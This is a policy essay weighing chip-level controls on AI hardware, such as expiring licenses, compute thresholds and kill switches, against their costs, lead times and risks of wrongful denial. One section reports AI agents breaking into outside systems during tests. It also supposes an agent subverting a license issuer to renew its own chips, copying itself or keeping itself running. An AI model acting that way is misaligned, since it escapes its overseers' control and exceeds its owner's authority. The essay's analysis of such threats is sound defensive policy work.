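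Building in a power to stop chips also costs money and creates a risk of abuse, even if the government never needs it. As an invented example, suppose the circuits add $50 to each of a million chips a year, or $300 million over six years, and there is a 5% chance that a government will ever need them. They are worth buying if having them in time would prevent more than $6 billion of harm. Now add a 1% chance that a thief or official uses them to stop chips wrongly, causing a $40 billion loss. That adds $400 million in expected losses, so the harm prevented must exceed $14 billion.

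O'Gara and colleagues' argument is much stronger for research than for installation, because a laboratory prototype shortens the wait without giving anyone power over a customer's chips. Ansari similarly advises governments to fund the development of immature mechanisms before writing laws that assume they exist. But research can't shorten the years it takes for new chips to replace old ones.

The Academies list handles lead time badly. Under Question 1, an approach that nobody can show to work is "unlikely to warrant further consideration". That standard would rule out nearly every chip function at the stage when designers have to choose it. The question also depends on supporters being able to state their objective. Lead time therefore needs its own question: when must designers choose the function, and what could it do to owners before any rule uses it?

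### A line that has to move

Every AI control must define which chips or models it covers, and technical progress makes any fixed definition less accurate. If the largest training runs keep growing about fourfold a year, raising the European Union's threshold tenfold, as some researchers recommend, would offset only about 20 months of growth. The AI Act allows updates to the threshold but, as Ansari notes, has no formula for them.

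Developers can also deliberately stay under a computing threshold. Ansari describes a case in which a company trains a large model above the threshold, never releases it, and sells only a smaller model distilled from it. Adjusting a finished model usually takes less than 1% of the original computation, so a rule that counts only the adjustment would miss the adjusted model. A limit on fast connections between chips may also become less effective over time. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) over ordinary internet connections, and in one project the computers synchronized only once every 38 minutes.

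A threshold low enough to cover small dangerous models would also cover universities and ordinary businesses. The July bill's threshold of $100 million in training costs has a different flaw, because as computing gets cheaper, a company could train an equally capable model for less and fall outside the law.

Choosing whether Congress or an agency moves the line means trading off speed against stability. The Standard notes that the Commerce Department can now permit or block advanced chip exports without Congress. An agency can keep up with new chips, but it can also change the line to please a president or a company. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress oversight, which could make it harder for a future administration to loosen the rules. A reasonable compromise would let the agency move the line but require it to publish its evidence and review the line on fixed dates.

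This doesn't need a new question. The National Academies committee asked which companies, products and services a mandate would cover, and Question 1 is about how long an approach will work as technology changes. Question 8 could include who may change the scope of the controls, how often and on what evidence.

### When the adversary is an AI system

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents had broken into outside organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. These incidents make it unsafe to assume that only people will attack a control, though they were network intrusions and are not evidence that an agent can defeat a lock inside a chip.

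Ma and Forzani point out that proposed chip controls are mostly meant to stop unauthorized people from using a chip. Ordinary computer security likewise assumes that an accountable person started each program. But an AI agent with broad permissions from an honest owner may do something the owner never intended, which makes it more like an insider threat than an outside intruder.

Some protections would hold against such an agent, because it can't make a signal travel faster than light or physically alter thousands of security blocks on a chip without human help. Petrie's blocks may therefore resist an AI agent better than they resist a military laboratory. The computers around the chips are more exposed, because an agent could attack a landmark server, the license issuer and several holders of a split key at the same time.

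Deterrence is also weaker because an AI agent has no export license to lose. If it misused chips that its operator had rented legally, a location check would find the chips where they should be, and their owner would still renew their licenses.

Ma and Forzani would put the throttle in circuits that no software can reach. They leave open who or what would detect the danger. If the signal to slow the chip came from outside, the agent or a person helping it could try to block it. With an expiring license, blocking messages eventually stops the chip, but someone still has to notice the agent and refuse the renewal.

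James reports that the July bill would exempt incidents that occur during red-teaming, in which testers attack a company's model to find its weaknesses. Companies shouldn't be punished for testing, but the exemption might also cover some of the incidents disclosed in the summer, which occurred during tests, depending on how the bill defines red-teaming.

Question 2 already covers exploitation by unauthorized third parties, including an AI agent attacking from outside. The Carnegie list needs a tenth scenario, in which a model running on an honest owner's licensed chips tries to keep running, copy itself or obtain license renewals.

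### All six concerns in one license

Suppose a cloud company in Malaysia owns 100,000 American chips with Petrie's security blocks and rents some of them to hospitals. An American agency issues the licenses, and each renewal restores the full allowance. The agency first has to decide how long a license should last.

| Length of license | Operations the cluster could still perform after a refusal | Longest outage the owner could survive by renewing halfway |
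|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 9 × 10²⁴ | 12 hours |
| 7 days | 6 × 10²⁵ | 3.5 days |
| 30 days | 2.6 × 10²⁶ | 15 days |

A 30-day license protects the hospitals well from an outage at the issuer, but it lets the cluster finish a run of more than 10²⁶ operations after the agency has refused to renew. A one-day license prevents that but protects the hospitals from an outage for only 12 hours. No license length works well for both preventing such runs and avoiding wrongful denial, because the first requires a short license and the second a long one.

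A power cut would cause a further problem for the hospitals under Petrie's design, because a chip's allowance is zero whenever it powers on. All 100,000 chips would need new licenses, even if the old ones had three weeks left. The company can't keep spares because each license must match a random number that the block generates. Petrie also describes a variant that uses a counter instead, so the issuer could predict the next number and sign a spare in advance. But a smuggler who stole the chip and the spare could use both.

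Splitting the key with the Malaysian government wouldn't solve the problem of trust between states. If either government's signature were enough, Malaysia could keep diverted chips running. If the license needed both signatures, the hospitals would depend on two governments instead of one.

Lead time affects the choice of issuer as well as the circuits. Petrie's design wires the issuer's public key into the chip, so a chip sold in 2031 would still depend on that key holder in 2036, whatever Congress decided in the meantime. He suggests using different keys for different batches to limit the damage if a key is stolen. That would also let Congress assign later batches to a new issuer, but not reassign earlier ones.

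The hardware also makes it difficult to change which chips are controlled. If officials decided in 2034 that these chips were too old to control, they couldn't release them with one last license, because the next power cut would reset the allowance. A sunset clause that closed the issuer would stop the chips from working. To keep them usable, the issuer would have to keep issuing licenses or publish its private key so that anyone could make them.

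An AI agent would probably attack the computer that issues the licenses. Petrie assumes a million chips with a thousand blocks each and two licenses per block per day, or two billion licenses a day. Among so many, an agent that controlled the computer could renew its own chips' licenses unnoticed.

The license would be easier to defend if its expiry slowed the chip instead of stopping it. Ansari describes a scheme in which chips fall back to 1% of their performance, which for a hospital is close to a shutdown. If they fell back to 20%, a hospital that normally used a tenth of its chips' capacity would notice little, while the whole cluster would need about 58 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. But a smuggler would also keep a fifth of each stolen chip's performance, and could make up the rest by smuggling five times as many chips.

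### The case for stopping at eight

Defenders of the 2018 list can reasonably object to adding anything. The committee deliberately wrote broad questions, and Bellovin and colleagues found serious faults in the CLEAR proposal for phones using only those. Prevention, moving thresholds and AI adversaries all fit into existing questions or scenarios. No early proposal can answer every question, so each added question gives opponents another reason to call for more study. When Paul proposed a bipartisan committee on the risks of superintelligent AI instead of Kennedy's bill, Kennedy replied that another study could delay action further. A longer list also makes it easier to forget the committee's warning that a flaw need not rule out a proposal.

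The objection is a good reason to keep the additions few, but not to reject them all. An evaluator could answer the eight questions about the Malaysian license without discovering that a power cut or a sunset clause would stop every chip. The question about lead time can also help a proposal's supporters, because opponents must then account for the harm of waiting.

Evaluators can prevent much of the obstruction by asking the same questions about current policy. Baker and colleagues note that American export controls on more than a dozen countries affect harmless uses as well as military ones. In November 2026, according to The Standard, the Commerce Department said it would restrict shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. If an export rule keeps a Malaysian hospital from getting chips, that is also a wrongful denial, and faster license renewal won't help the hospital.
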